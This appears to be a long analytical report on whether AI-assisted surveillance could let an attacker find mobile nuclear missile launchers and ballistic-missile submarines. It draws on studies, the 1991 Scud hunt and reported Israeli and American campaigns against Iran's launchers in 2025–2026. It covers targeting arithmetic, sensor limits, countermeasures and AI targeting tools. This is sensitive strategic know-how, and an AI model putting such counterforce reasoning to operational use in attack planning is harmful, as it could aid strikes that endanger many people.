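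Continuous radar coverage requires a great many satellites. Fetter and Sankaran base the large satellites below on a 2007 study by the Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress. They compare them with the small satellites that the Finnish company ICEYE now operates.

| Radar satellites | What they could do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 21 large | Image a given area 20–40% of the time at 1-metre resolution; observe fairly fast vehicles 40–67% of the time at best | $33–46 billion to design and build, $33–49 billion to run for 20 years |
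| 88 large | Image a given area 75% of the time at 1-metre resolution | About $1 billion for each additional satellite |
| 300 large | Image a given area 75% of the time at 0.1-metre resolution | About $1 billion for each additional satellite |
| 18 small (ICEYE) | Take images with resolution down to 0.25 metres, but search the ground about 100 times more slowly than a large satellite | $5–10 million each |

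The large satellites were prohibitively expensive, but a fleet of small ones could cost less. As a crude comparison, if each small satellite searches a hundredth as fast as a large one, about 2,100 of them would match the 21 large ones and cost roughly $10 billion to $21 billion to build, excluding launch costs. A fleet of this size is now plausible, since SpaceX already had more than 5,800 communication satellites in orbit by April 2024. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could keep a persistent watch on the Earth's surface.

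MacDonald is more sceptical in *Hide and Seek*, his 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He simulated constellations of radar satellites searching for launchers, then modelled attacks based on what they found. Tracking the launchers took at least 50 satellites and a system costing a few hundred billion dollars. He also judged that cheap countermeasures could defeat such a system, so he thought space radar was unlikely to undermine the survival of mobile missiles. Li reached a similar view of an earlier American radar proposal in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, although he did not think China's DF-31 missiles were sure to survive an attack by an arsenal as large as America's.

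Drones can stay over one area much longer than a satellite can, and Horowitz includes them among the technologies that could make launchers easier to target. But they cannot fly over a rival's territory in peacetime, and in wartime they have to survive its air defences. Groups of small satellites can also locate a launcher by triangulating its radio signals, but only if its crew transmits.

### Recognising a launcher

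Machine learning helps most with analysing data after they have been collected. Automatic change detection compares two images of the same place and marks the differences, such as fresh tracks or an empty shelter at a missile base. Software can do this for every base, lay-by and forest clearing along thousands of kilometres of road, whereas an analyst can cover only a few bases.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the hunt for launchers on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. Winter-Levy described finding launchers as a kind of pattern recognition for which AI is in many ways proven. He said the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can read and has plenty of examples for training AI, since China parades its launchers through Beijing.

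Launchers are a tiny share of the vehicles the software looks at, and this low base rate means that even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 500,000 heavy lorries on its roads. Software that recognises 99% of the launchers and mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a launcher would flag 99 launchers and 500 lorries, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Requiring two sensors with independent errors to agree would reduce the false alarms to about one every two searches. But the software would then miss about two launchers instead of one, which an attacker who needs to find all 100 could not easily accept.

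These figures are illustrative, because governments keep their own programmes secret. Even the attackers may not know how well their software would perform in a war. Bracken notes that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, so nobody has data on what such a dispersal looks like. Fetter and Sankaran add that a country may keep its best countermeasures, including decoys and camouflage, out of peacetime exercises. In a war, the software would then face data very different from its training data. Its operators could learn from their mistakes during a long conventional war, but probably not in the days before a nuclear one.

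### Tracking between looks

A launcher keeps moving after the satellite has passed. At 40 km/h, it can be up to 20 kilometres away in any direction after 30 minutes, which gives a search area of about 1,260 square kilometres (π × 20²). After five minutes, the area is only about 35 square kilometres, or 36 times smaller, because it grows with the square of the elapsed time.

Roads reduce both figures. A launcher confined to a single road is somewhere on a 40-kilometre stretch after half an hour, or on about 7 kilometres after five minutes. Machine learning can reduce them further by identifying which bridges can carry the vehicle, where crews usually stop and how fast they drive at night. Winter-Levy thinks AI might shrink both the area to search and the area to attack by orders of magnitude. That is plausible for a force with regular habits, but crews who know that someone is studying their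 habits can change them.

Tracking a launcher also requires identifying the same vehicle at each new look. When a launcher and several lorries enter a tunnel and come out at different times, the software must distinguish the launcher from the lorries. Suppose it gets this right 99% of the time and has to do it every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of keeping an unbroken track all day is only about 6%. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance rises to about 75%. An attacker can find a lost launcher again, but to choose when to strike, it needs good tracks on all the launchers at the same time.

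### Getting a weapon there in time

Fetter and Sankaran put the flight time of long-range ballistic missiles at 20 to 40 minutes. Cruise missiles launched from aircraft or submarines would take hours to reach nuclear forces inside Russia or China. Satellites could keep tracking the launcher during the flight, but the weapon could not use the new data because the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive information after launch. It fears that an enemy could interfere with the messages or even divert a warhead. A ballistic missile's warheads also cannot manoeuvre once the missile releases them, about ten minutes after launch.

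A mobile launcher can keep moving between the last image taken before an attacking missile is launched and the missile's impact. Suppose the image takes 10 minutes to arrive, analysts need an hour to find the launcher in it, commanders take 10 minutes to decide and pass on the target, and the missile flies for 30. The launcher has then had 110 minutes to move and could be anywhere in about 16,900 square kilometres. If machine learning software cuts the analysts' hour to one minute, the area falls to about 3,600 square kilometres. But even if every step before launch took no time, the launcher could still move during the missile's flight, leaving an area of about 1,260 square kilometres.

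The attacker could respond with a barrage of enough nuclear warheads to cover everywhere the launcher might have gone. If one warhead could destroy a launcher within 2.5 kilometres, eight would cover the 40-kilometre stretch of a single road. Covering the whole circle would take at least 64. These rough numbers fit Fetter and Sankaran's estimates of several to a dozen warheads for each launcher that has to stay on one road, and at least several dozen for each that can use other roads or drive across country. Against 100 launchers that can leave their road, the attacker would need thousands of warheads.

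Bracken expects AI to guide hypersonic missiles to mobile targets, but their speed would help less than their reputation suggests. In modelling by Cameron Tracy and David Wright, cited by Fetter and Sankaran, a hypersonic glider takes 19 minutes to cover 6,000 kilometres, compared with 25 for an ordinary ballistic warhead. The glider's ability to steer for most of its flight is more useful. To use it against a moving launcher, however, the attacker would have to send the glider new target positions during flight, and the United States has kept such links out of its nuclear missiles because of the risk of interference.

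Distances are much shorter in Korea. South Korea has been building Kill Chain, a system meant to detect North Korean launch preparations and destroy the missiles with conventional weapons before they can be launched. Bowers and Hiim report in *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas* that South Korea planned to spend about $28 billion on this and related forces from 2020 to 2024, compared with $7 billion in its plan for 2016 to 2020. They add that North Korea was already redesigning its forces to survive, which would force South Korea to keep making very expensive adjustments.

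### Destroying every launcher

If an attacker solved all these problems well enough to destroy each launcher with 95% probability, and the outcomes were independent, five of 100 launchers would survive on average. The chance of destroying all 100 would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. With a 99% success rate against each launcher, one would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would still be only about 37%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9% against each one.

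If an attack has five steps and each works 99% of the time, the whole attack works about 95% of the time, so 95% is not a pessimistic assumption. Improving the software that recognises launchers from 99% to 100% would raise the total only to about 96%.

Real failures would probably not be independent. A new kind of camouflage or a jammed satellite link could save many launchers at once. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the entire system works on 95 days out of 100 and fails completely on the other five. The average number of survivors is still five, but the attacker now has a 95% chance of destroying every launcher and a 5% chance of destroying none. The odds of complete success are much better than the independent calculation implies, but attacking on a day when the system fails would be a disaster, and the attacker has no sure way of identifying those days in advance.

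Horowitz makes a similar objection. He argues that an attacker needs to track all the launchers across a large country at the same time, send their positions to the weapons and strike before they move, so knowing where a launcher is at one moment is not enough. He thinks so much could go wrong against an opponent who is trying to hide that an attacker would probably hesitate. Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist on nuclear weapons, raised an earlier version of this doubt in Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017). He asked whether anyone could combine so much data very reliably and get it to the people who needed it in time. Faster processors and better software have reduced the doubt about timing more than the doubt about reliability.

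Lalwani and Winter-Levy point out that the attacker would have to coordinate strikes on the launchers with attacks on the rest of the country's nuclear forces, within minutes or hours. The defender's cheapest countermeasures are hanging netting over roads, building decoys and driving faster, none of which needs advanced technology. In a crisis, it could also attack the satellites. Lalwani also asks whether a president would believe a report that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

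Their argument is strongest against the idea of a perfect first strike on Russia or China. It is weaker for a country with a few dozen launchers and a small road network. If each of 20 launchers has a 99% chance of being destroyed, the chance that all 20 are destroyed is about 82%. Lieber and Press, whose road model covered North Korea, also expect weaker countries with smaller arsenals to struggle most.

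### The labelled images of American bases in 2026

The clearest public example of AI-assisted satellite surveillance in war involves conventional forces. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), MizarVision, a Chinese firm founded in 2021, combines Chinese and Western data and uses AI to identify the number, type and position of aircraft and missile defences. Its first large batch of images of the American build-up in the Middle East appeared on 20 February 2026, eight days before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell* describes labelled photographs of American aircraft at Ovda Air Base in Israel, fighters in Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and naval movements in the Arabian Sea. According to Defence Security Asia's *Chinese AI Startup Made US F-22 Stealth Jets Visible*, the aircraft at Ovda included F-22s, which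 are designed to be hard to detect by radar but can still be photographed from above.

*China’s high quality commercial satellites images upend the space-based intelligence balance* (Aris, 2026) describes another image, which showed more than a dozen American aircraft at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. MizarVision released it before Iran struck the base. FlightGlobal reported that Iran later attacked several of the sites and forces the firm had shown. The evidence that Iran used the images comes from American defence intelligence, which ABC News cited on 5 April. According to the account of that intelligence in Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases*, Iranian forces used the images to refine their targeting, and the automatic labels let them identify equipment in minutes rather than hours.

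By early May, Iranian strikes had damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at American military sites, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026). That total covers the whole campaign. Iran would have attacked some of these sites without any help, since large air bases are not secret. The labels probably mattered more for choosing what to hit inside a base.

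An air base is one of the easiest places to use this technology. The software has to search only a few square kilometres, at a known location, for large objects with distinctive shapes on open concrete. If cloud covers the base one day, an image from the next day may be good enough. Fuel tanks and hangars will still be there when a missile arrives, and so will many of the aircraft. Iran could also do serious damage even if it missed most of its targets, whereas a state trying to disarm a nuclear rival would fail if it missed that many.

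The American missile-defence batteries in the images are a slightly closer comparison with nuclear launchers, because trucks carry their launchers too. But the batteries have to stay near whatever they are defending, while a dispersed nuclear launcher can sit in a tunnel all day, move at night and stay off the radio.

Nuclear launchers still in their garrisons are much more like the aircraft at Ovda, because their locations are also known. Fetter and Sankaran worry about this stage in particular. Even a state that can't track launchers once they disperse may see its rival preparing to move them and think this is its last chance to destroy them.

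## What did the hunts for Iran's missile launchers in 2025 and 2026 show?

Israel hunted Iran's mobile missile launchers from the air during a twelve-day war in June 2025, and again, with the United States, in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Iran's missiles carried conventional warheads, but their launchers hide, move and fire much as nuclear ones do. The two campaigns are the best recent test of whether an attacker can find mobile launchers in large numbers.

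### The Scud hunt of 1991

The usual comparison is with the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired 86 Soviet-designed Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Over 43 days, the American-led coalition made roughly 1,500 strikes on targets connected with Iraq's ballistic missiles. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, an official American study excerpted in PBS Frontline's *weapons*, could not confirm that the coalition's fixed-wing aircraft had destroyed a single one. Most, and perhaps all, of the objects they hit seem to have been decoys, tanker lorries and other vehicles that looked like launchers on infrared and radar sensors.

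Aircrews saw 42 Scud launches but could find the target well enough to attack it only eight times. More than 80% of the launches took place at night. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*, a launch crew could be five miles away within ten minutes of firing, which left 78 square miles (about 200 square kilometres) to search.

Iraq's launch rate fell from five a day in the first ten days to slightly more than one a day afterwards, even though no launcher was confirmed destroyed from the air. The air patrols may have forced crews to spend more time hiding. A falling launch rate is therefore a poor measure of how many launchers have been destroyed.

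### The twelve-day war of June 2025

Israel did much better in 2025. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* reconstructs the campaign from public sources. On 13 June, about 200 fighter jets attacked more than 100 targets, killing senior commanders and hitting air defences and missile sites. By the next night, Israeli jets were spending two and a half hours at a time over Tehran, and Israel lost no crewed aircraft during the campaign. Armed drones stayed over the relevant parts of Iran throughout the campaign and sometimes hit launchers shortly before they were due to fire.

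The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya reported an analysis by the missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann, who thinks this was arguably the first air campaign to hit mobile launchers successfully at scale. Surprise helped, because Iran's launch network was not seriously prepared for a sudden attack, according to ynet's *Game-changer partnership*.

The size of the success is less certain. A few days into the war, Israel claimed to have destroyed a third of the launchers (The War Zone, *One Third Of Iran’s Long-Range Missile Launchers Destroyed, Israel Claims*, 2025). ProPublica, which interviewed ten present and former Israeli intelligence officials, later reported that Iran had lost 80% of its launchers and about half of its 3,000 ballistic missiles. Yet when the next war began eight months later, Israeli estimates put Iran's arsenal at about 500 launchers and up to 2,500 ballistic missiles. To go from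 1,500 missiles to 2,500 in that time, Iran would have needed to build about 125 a month, and more if it also replaced those it had fired. Either Iran rebuilt very quickly or some of these figures were wrong.

### How the 2026 hunt worked

The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026), an article from the Financial Times, describes how the crews worked from "missile cities", networks of tunnels under tens of feet of hard rock. They could load a missile and enter its flight data in the tunnels in as little as an hour. Once outside, they needed about ten minutes to set up and fire from a prepared site, and up to half an hour more from a roadside or field.

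Drones watched the tunnel exits and attacked launchers as they came out. If a crew managed to fire, satellites detected the heat of the launch and passed the position to drones, jets and missile units. The attackers collapsed some tunnel entrances and apparently left others open, so that crews would have to leave through exits they were already watching. Iran also hid launchers in barns, in thickets and under bridges, but these launchers had to be resupplied with missiles, and the supply lorries gave clues to their locations.

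Iranian missile fire dropped steeply. Iran launched as many as 165 ballistic missiles at the United Arab Emirates on the first day of the war and seven on 5 March. On 19 March the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that missile attacks on American forces had fallen by 90%. The experience of 1991 is a reason for caution in interpreting this decline. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment suggested in The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) that Iran might be firing less to save its launchers. Iran also never stopped firing. By early April it was still launching as many as 20 missiles a day at Israel, according to The Soufan Center's *Iran’s Missile and Drone Arsenal Remains Potent* (2026).

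### How many launchers were left?

The table below lists the main public estimates by date. The March figures come from The Irish Times, The Express Tribune and Vilches Arguello's *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (2026). The April figures come from a CNN article by Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*. The May figures come from two articles in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Washington Post's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump's Hormuz blockade for months* (2026) and the New York Times's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026).

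| Date in 2026 | Whose estimate | State of Iran's launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Israeli military | More than 300 destroyed |
| 9 March | Outside analysts | Plausibly 100 to 200 left |
| 11 March | Israeli chief of staff | One third destroyed and one third disabled; about 160 of 500 usable |
| 12 March | Israeli officials | About two-thirds destroyed, compared with 60% a week earlier |
| 13 March | Two Western assessments | 60% destroyed |
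| 2 April | US intelligence | About half intact, possibly including buried launchers |
| 2 April | Israeli military officials | 20–25% operational, excluding buried launchers |
| 7 May | A US official | About 75% of pre-war mobile launchers left |
| 12 May | US intelligence | About 70% of mobile launchers still in the field |

The estimated share of surviving launchers roughly doubled between March and May, even though the bombing continued until a ceasefire on 7 April. Much of the disagreement comes from what each government counted. The Israelis left out launchers that strikes had trapped in tunnels, while the American total may have included them. ynet's *US intelligence* reported both that about 25% of the launchers were operational and that more than half of the inventory remained. The Israeli figure is the better guide to what Iran could fire that week, while the American figure better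 reflects what it might have again once its crews had dug the launchers out.

Israeli officials also used the word "destroyed" loosely. On 12 March they said two-thirds of the launchers had been destroyed, but a day earlier they had listed half of those as only disabled. If Iran later recovered all the disabled ones, about 67% of its launchers would have survived. That is close to the American figures for May, although nearly four more weeks of bombing should have destroyed others. The claim of more than 300 destroyed is harder to reconcile with the May estimates. If Iran started with 500 launchers and still had 70–75% of them, it had lost only 125 to 150.

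Iran could recover because the attackers had mostly sealed the tunnels instead of destroying them. The United States had few bombs that could reach deep bunkers and wanted to keep some for possible wars with North Korea and China. One missile city near Yazd extends more than 1,500 feet (460 metres) into a granite mountain. A CNN investigation cited by the Soufan Center found that strikes had hit 77% of the visible tunnel entrances, but that activity at the sites soon resumed. Iranian crews sometimes reopened a site within hours, and the attackers began bombing their bulldozers. By early May, Iran had regained access to about 90% of its underground missile sites and had repaired some damaged missiles.

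Decoys also distorted the count, because destroying one adds to the list of kills without reducing the force. 19FortyFive's *Iran’s Missile Attacks Dropped 90%* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Iran's dummy launchers made it hard for American commanders to know how many real ones were left.

Estimates of how many missiles Iran had left varied even more. Around the start of April, Israeli ministers heard that it had 300 to 400 ballistic missiles. In early May, President Donald Trump said it had "probably 18, 19 percent" of its missiles left, while his intelligence agencies put the figure at about 70%. The agencies' figure doesn't fit a pre-war stock of 2,500, of which 70% would be 1,750. Iran had fired at least 789 missiles by mid-March, which would leave no more than about 1,711 even if the bombing had destroyed none. The pre-war figure may have been too low, as the Soufan Center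 thinks likely, or the agencies may have included other kinds of missile.

The estimates were no more precise by the autumn. In November, American officials estimated with low confidence that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). New production explains only part of that range. Israel National News' *Iran still has 1,700 ballistic missiles, produces 50 monthly* (2026) reports a Western estimate of 50 new missiles a month, which would add up to about 350 since the ceasefire.

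### What AI did

The most specific evidence comes from a senior Israeli military official quoted in ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield*. The Israeli air force used a system called Tashan to identify launchers in Iran, Lebanon and Yemen immediately after they fired, so that aircraft could attack them. Other software helped plan and synchronise hundreds of strikes at once. In CTech's *From drones to warnings* (2026), the official said that the military does not let AI make life-and-death decisions by itself.

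American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data on one map. It also suggests which unit should attack a target and with what. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders could also use Anthropic's language model, Claude, to produce ranked lists of targets such as radar stations and missile batteries. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before.

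These accounts show that AI sped up data processing and strike planning, but not how many hidden launchers it found that human analysts would have missed. Klare's figures for the 13,000 American targets cover command posts, air defences and factories but not launchers. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026). An Israeli officer told All Israel News that AI-processed data had supported missions against missile threats, but would not explain how.

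The evidence for 2025 is thinner. Euronews (2025) reported that one officer said AI had helped sift large amounts of intelligence. The Israeli defence ministry's review, *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion* (2025), praises AI only in general terms. It is much more specific about other tools, citing more than 12,000 satellite images of Iranian territory and more than 500 strikes and interceptions by drones, which also hunted launchers.

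According to Hoffmann, Israel and the United States succeeded against Iran's launchers in 2026 because they had learned before the war where Iran stored them and which routes they would take when they dispersed, and because a presumably large number of drones then kept watch "with near impunity". In 2025, Israeli agents inside Iran had also helped by supplying intelligence, and Israel had smuggled in armed drones.

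A comparison with 1991 supports Hoffmann's emphasis on drones. American satellites could already detect a Scud launch by its heat and quickly pass on a warning, according to the US Department of Defense's account of that war. The coalition struggled to find the launcher on the ground before it hid. By 2026 a drone with modern sensors might already be circling overhead, and it could stay there because strikes had destroyed as much as 80% of Iran's air defences. The attackers still did not fully control the air. Iran shot down an American F-15E fighter on 3 April, according to Middle East Eye's *Iran still maintains half its missile launchers and drones, US assessment finds* (2026).

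AI may still have been important, because drones can collect far more video than people can watch. The Israeli official said operations of this scale would have been impossible even months earlier. But the attackers used drones, spies, satellites and software together, and nobody has published data that would separate their effects.

### How far the results apply to nuclear forces

Both campaigns would have failed as attempts to disarm a nuclear power in a single strike, though neither was one. In 2026, Iran fired missiles throughout the 38 days before the ceasefire, including up to 165 at a single country on the first day. Iran had no nuclear warheads, but if even a few of those missiles had carried them, the later success against launchers would have come too late. Even by the lowest Israeli count, Iran could still use 20–25% of 500 launchers, or 100 to 125, after five weeks of bombing.

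Many of the launchers that the attackers caught had been exposed in order to fire. Tashan, the best-documented use of AI in the hunt, operated after a launch. In a disarming strike, however, the attacker must find the launchers before any of them fires, and a nuclear-armed defender need not send crews out every day to keep up a bombardment. The attacker would also have to destroy Russia's or China's air defences before slow drones could circle overhead, and that would give plenty of warning.

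In some respects, though, the Iranian case understates the danger. A nuclear warhead doesn't have to land as close to a launcher as a conventional bomb does, and an attacker willing to use nuclear weapons would be less limited by a shortage of bunker-busting bombs. An attacker could also prevent undamaged launchers from retaliating for as long as it kept their tunnel exits blocked. A small nuclear power with weak air defences, such as North Korea, would have the most to fear from these methods. However, according to The National Interest's *The First Gulf War Shows How Hard It Is* (2020), North Korea's mobile launchers, far more numerous than Iraq's had been, could probably survive the opening days of a war.

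An attacker would also have to know how many launchers there were to begin with. In Iran, the United States had satellites, drones overhead and video of its own strikes, yet American and Israeli officials disagreed about how many launchers were left. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's forces, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* that such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information". Before a first strike, the attacker would have no drones overhead or wreckage to examine.

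Such doubt discourages an attack only if leaders take it seriously. On 9 March, ten days into the war, Trump said that Iran had "nothing left in a military sense". About three weeks later, US intelligence agencies estimated that half of Iran's launchers were intact.

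## Can AI make ballistic-missile submarines detectable?

A ballistic-missile submarine is much harder to find than a mobile launcher. The cameras, radar and heat sensors that found Iran's launchers cannot see far into seawater. Sound travels much further, so navies hunt submarines mainly by listening.

AI could help navies find ballistic-missile submarines by extracting more information from the sensors they already have, and navies and companies are already testing this use. It could also speed up the research that leads to new sensors, but the case for this is based mostly on scenarios.

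### How navies find submarines

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones, called hydrophones, to listen for a submarine's machinery and propeller. The submarine cannot tell that anyone is listening. But passive sonar usually gives only the direction of a sound, so the hunter has to manoeuvre, or compare directions from several places, to work out the distance. Modern submarines are also very quiet. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that they occasionally collide, as two ballistic-missile submarines, the British HMS *Vanguard* and the French *Le Triomphant*, did in the Atlantic in 2009.

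Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo. It works even against a silent submarine, but the submarine can generally hear the pulse from much further away than the sender can detect the echo, which gives the submarine time to move away.

Other sensors detect a submarine's physical effects on its surroundings. The table draws on Stefanick and on Fetter and Sankaran.

| Method | What it detects | Reach | Main limits |
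|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic sensors | Distortion of the Earth's magnetic field by a steel hull | A few hundred metres to about 1 km | The signal fades with the cube of the distance |
| Electric-field sensors | Weak electric fields around the hull | Tens of metres | Natural electrical noise |
| Gravity sensors | The submarine's mass | A few hundred metres at best | Seabed features can look similar |
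| Radar on satellites or aircraft | Traces of the wake at the surface | Wide areas | Much less effective if the submarine is slow or deep, or the wind is strong |
| Laser light from satellites | Reflections from objects in the upper ocean | Wide areas | Cloud, which covers 50% to nearly 80% of the Taiwan Strait on average |

Short-range sensors are most useful at chokepoints, the narrow passages that submarines have to use. The Miyako Strait, between the East China Sea and the Pacific, is about 250 kilometres wide. Chinese naval researchers estimated in a 2021 study, cited by Stefanick, that a large American seabed array there could detect a slow submarine from 5 to 63 kilometres away, depending on the conditions and the listening method. Five such arrays could cover the strait if each had a range of 30 kilometres, but it would take 25 if the range were only 5 kilometres.

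### The passive sonar equation

Engineers predict whether a passive sonar will detect a submarine by adding and subtracting quantities in decibels (dB). This is a logarithmic scale on which every 10 dB means a tenfold change in power. The standard equation is:

SE = SL − TL − (NL − AG) − DT

- **SE**, signal excess, is the margin above what the system needs for a detection. At zero, it detects the submarine about half the time.
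- **SL**, source level, is the sound the submarine gives off, expressed as its level 1 metre away.
- **TL**, transmission loss, is how much the sound weakens on its way to the sensor.
- **NL**, noise level, is the background noise at the sensor from ships, waves, animals and the hunter's own machinery.
- **AG**, array gain, is the improvement from combining many hydrophones so that they favour sound from one direction.
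- **DT**, detection threshold, is how far the signal must stand above the remaining noise for the system to report it without too many false alarms.

Better signal processing can raise the array gain, lower the detection threshold and filter out some of the hunter's own noise. It does not affect the source level or the transmission loss, which depend on the submarine and the sea.

A hypothetical submarine has a source level of 120 dB in background noise of 65 dB, and the sonar has an array gain of 15 dB and a detection threshold of 10 dB. The signal excess reaches zero when the transmission loss is 120 − 65 + 15 − 10 = 60 dB. If the sound spreads equally in all directions, the loss is 20 × log₁₀(r), where r is the distance in metres, so the detection range is 1,000 metres.

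If new software lowers the threshold by 6 dB, the sonar can tolerate a loss of 66 dB, and its range doubles to about 2,000 metres. The area within range quadruples, from about 3 to about 13 square kilometres. But if the submarine's builders then make it 6 dB quieter, the range falls back to 1,000 metres. A moving sensor gains less from the lower threshold than a fixed one, because doubling the range only doubles the width of the strip it searches.

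A gain of 6 dB is hard to get. It takes either about four times as many hydrophones, if the noise at each is independent, or about sixteen times as much listening time for a simple detector of broadband noise. Stefanick points out that longer arrays need larger vehicles, and that random changes in the water limit the benefit of both methods. He expects the gains from better processing to be smaller than those navies get from making submarines quieter.

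The sea can change the result by much more than 6 dB. East of the Chinese island of Hainan, a small change in direction can alter the transmission loss by 20 to 30 dB. If sound spreads equally in all directions, 20 dB is a tenfold difference in range. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can also vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Software trained in one place or season may therefore do badly in another, a problem known as distribution shift.

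### AI and today's sensors

According to Stefanick, reviews of the research suggest that machine learning works best on sonar data when engineers combine it with ocean physics and older signal-processing methods. With enough training data, it can outperform conventional software at particular tasks, such as classifying sounds. But its performance drops when the signal is faint compared with the noise, as it is with a quiet submarine.

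Several developers have recently shown such systems. The US Navy and Lockheed Martin tested SensorMAX at RIMPAC, a multinational exercise in the Pacific. *Lockheed Martin, US Navy test AI-powered SensorMAX sonar at RIMPAC 26* (Singsit, 2026) describes SensorMAX as a retrainable AI sonar system, and *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) also reports the test. In a British programme, the company Voyant demonstrated software to get more out of existing sonars (Naval News, *VOYANT Demonstrates Software-Defined Approach to Strengthen ASW Operations*, 2026). *AI company Helsing unveils swarming underwater surveillance drones* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a system in which AI processes data from a group of underwater drones.

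These projects are good evidence that AI is making existing sensors more useful. But a developer's demonstration is weak evidence of how often a system would find a very quiet submarine whose crew is trying to avoid detection.

Chinese researchers have made much stronger claims. In August 2025 a team at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute published a study of an AI system for hunting submarines. Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the system could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5%. According to DW, the German broadcaster, the system combines data from sonar buoys and hydrophones with measurements of temperature and salinity to map the underwater environment.

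Army Recognition's *China Claims Artificial Intelligence Breakthrough Threatening the Stealth of US Nuclear Submarines* reports that the 5% figure comes from simulations. In a simulation, the researchers decide how noisy the submarine is, how the water carries sound and how the captain reacts. A helicopter can search only a small part of an ocean, so the searchers would first have to know roughly where the submarine was.

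The source also warrants caution. Kirchberger (2023), in *China's Submarine Industrial Base*, writes that Beijing advertises breakthroughs in arms production and routinely spreads disinformation about its progress. The War Zone notes that the *South China Morning Post* has previously reported on extraordinary Chinese weapons that never materialised.

Another Chinese study reports that an AI system for torpedoes distinguished submarines from decoys with 92.2% accuracy in early tests, according to The Defense Post's *China’s AI Torpedo Tech Claims to See Through Submarine Decoys*. But a torpedo does this only after someone has found the submarine and fired.

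An AI system that scores highly on one test can also do badly when the test changes. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force program that learned to recognise a missile from sensor data taken at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data on several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only 25% of the time, while reporting a success rate of 90%.

### OpenAI's tenfold scenario

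Laird took his submarine example from *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026). They ask readers to imagine that by 2030 AI has made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. Twelve Columbia-class submarines will replace the present American fleet. In this scenario, Pruet and colleagues write, by the time the last one first deploys, undersea sensing would be fifty years ahead of where planners expected it to be at the end of that submarine's life.

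If undersea sensing advanced at ten times its normal pace from 2030 to 2040, it would make a century of progress and reach the level otherwise expected in 2130. The US Navy designed the Columbia class to serve for 42 years, so a submarine that first deployed around 2040 would retire around 2082, about fifty years before sensing would reach that level at the normal pace.

The tenfold figure, however, is an assumption that Pruet and colleagues use as an illustration, and they say they avoid predicting timelines. The scenario also treats scientific knowledge as the main obstacle. AI may help design a better sensor quickly, but a navy still has to manufacture it, test it in different seas and seasons, and keep large numbers working. Meanwhile, the defender's engineers could use AI to make submarines quieter.

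Pruet and colleagues also cite long-running research on using AI to pick out faint magnetic signals and to combine several kinds of data. AI is also beginning to show promise in the search for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, although nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when the paper appeared in February 2026. Some of the most sensitive magnetic sensors use superconductors, which need heavy cooling. Such a material could reduce the cooling needed, making the sensors easier to put on a drone.

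A superconducting magnetic sensor would still have a short range. According to Fetter and Sankaran, it can be 1,000 times as sensitive as a conventional sensor, but because the signal fades with the cube of the distance, this extends the range only tenfold, from a few hundred metres to a few kilometres. They put the theoretical limit for quantum sensors at perhaps 10 kilometres. Natural changes in the Earth's magnetic field are also many orders of magnitude larger than the smallest signal such a sensor can measure. A better superconductor could make these sensors more practical and more numerous, but a few of them still could not cover an ocean.

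### Forecasts of transparent oceans

Some researchers expect most of the oceans to become "transparent", meaning that sensors could find submarines there. The best-known forecast is *Transparent Oceans*, a 2020 Australian National University study by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues. They concluded that the oceans were likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to become transparent by the 2050s. They expected progress in hiding submarines to reduce the probability of detection only from "very likely" to "likely". They also thought chokepoints would become less important, because hunters would no longer need to wait at them.

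Bradbury and colleagues looked at broad areas of science instead of particular sensors. They combined their assessments using Intelfuze, a program that produces probabilities from uncertain and sometimes speculative information. This is a reasonable way to organise expert judgement about the distant future, but the results are only as reliable as those judgements, and they don't identify a sensor that would make the submarines detectable.

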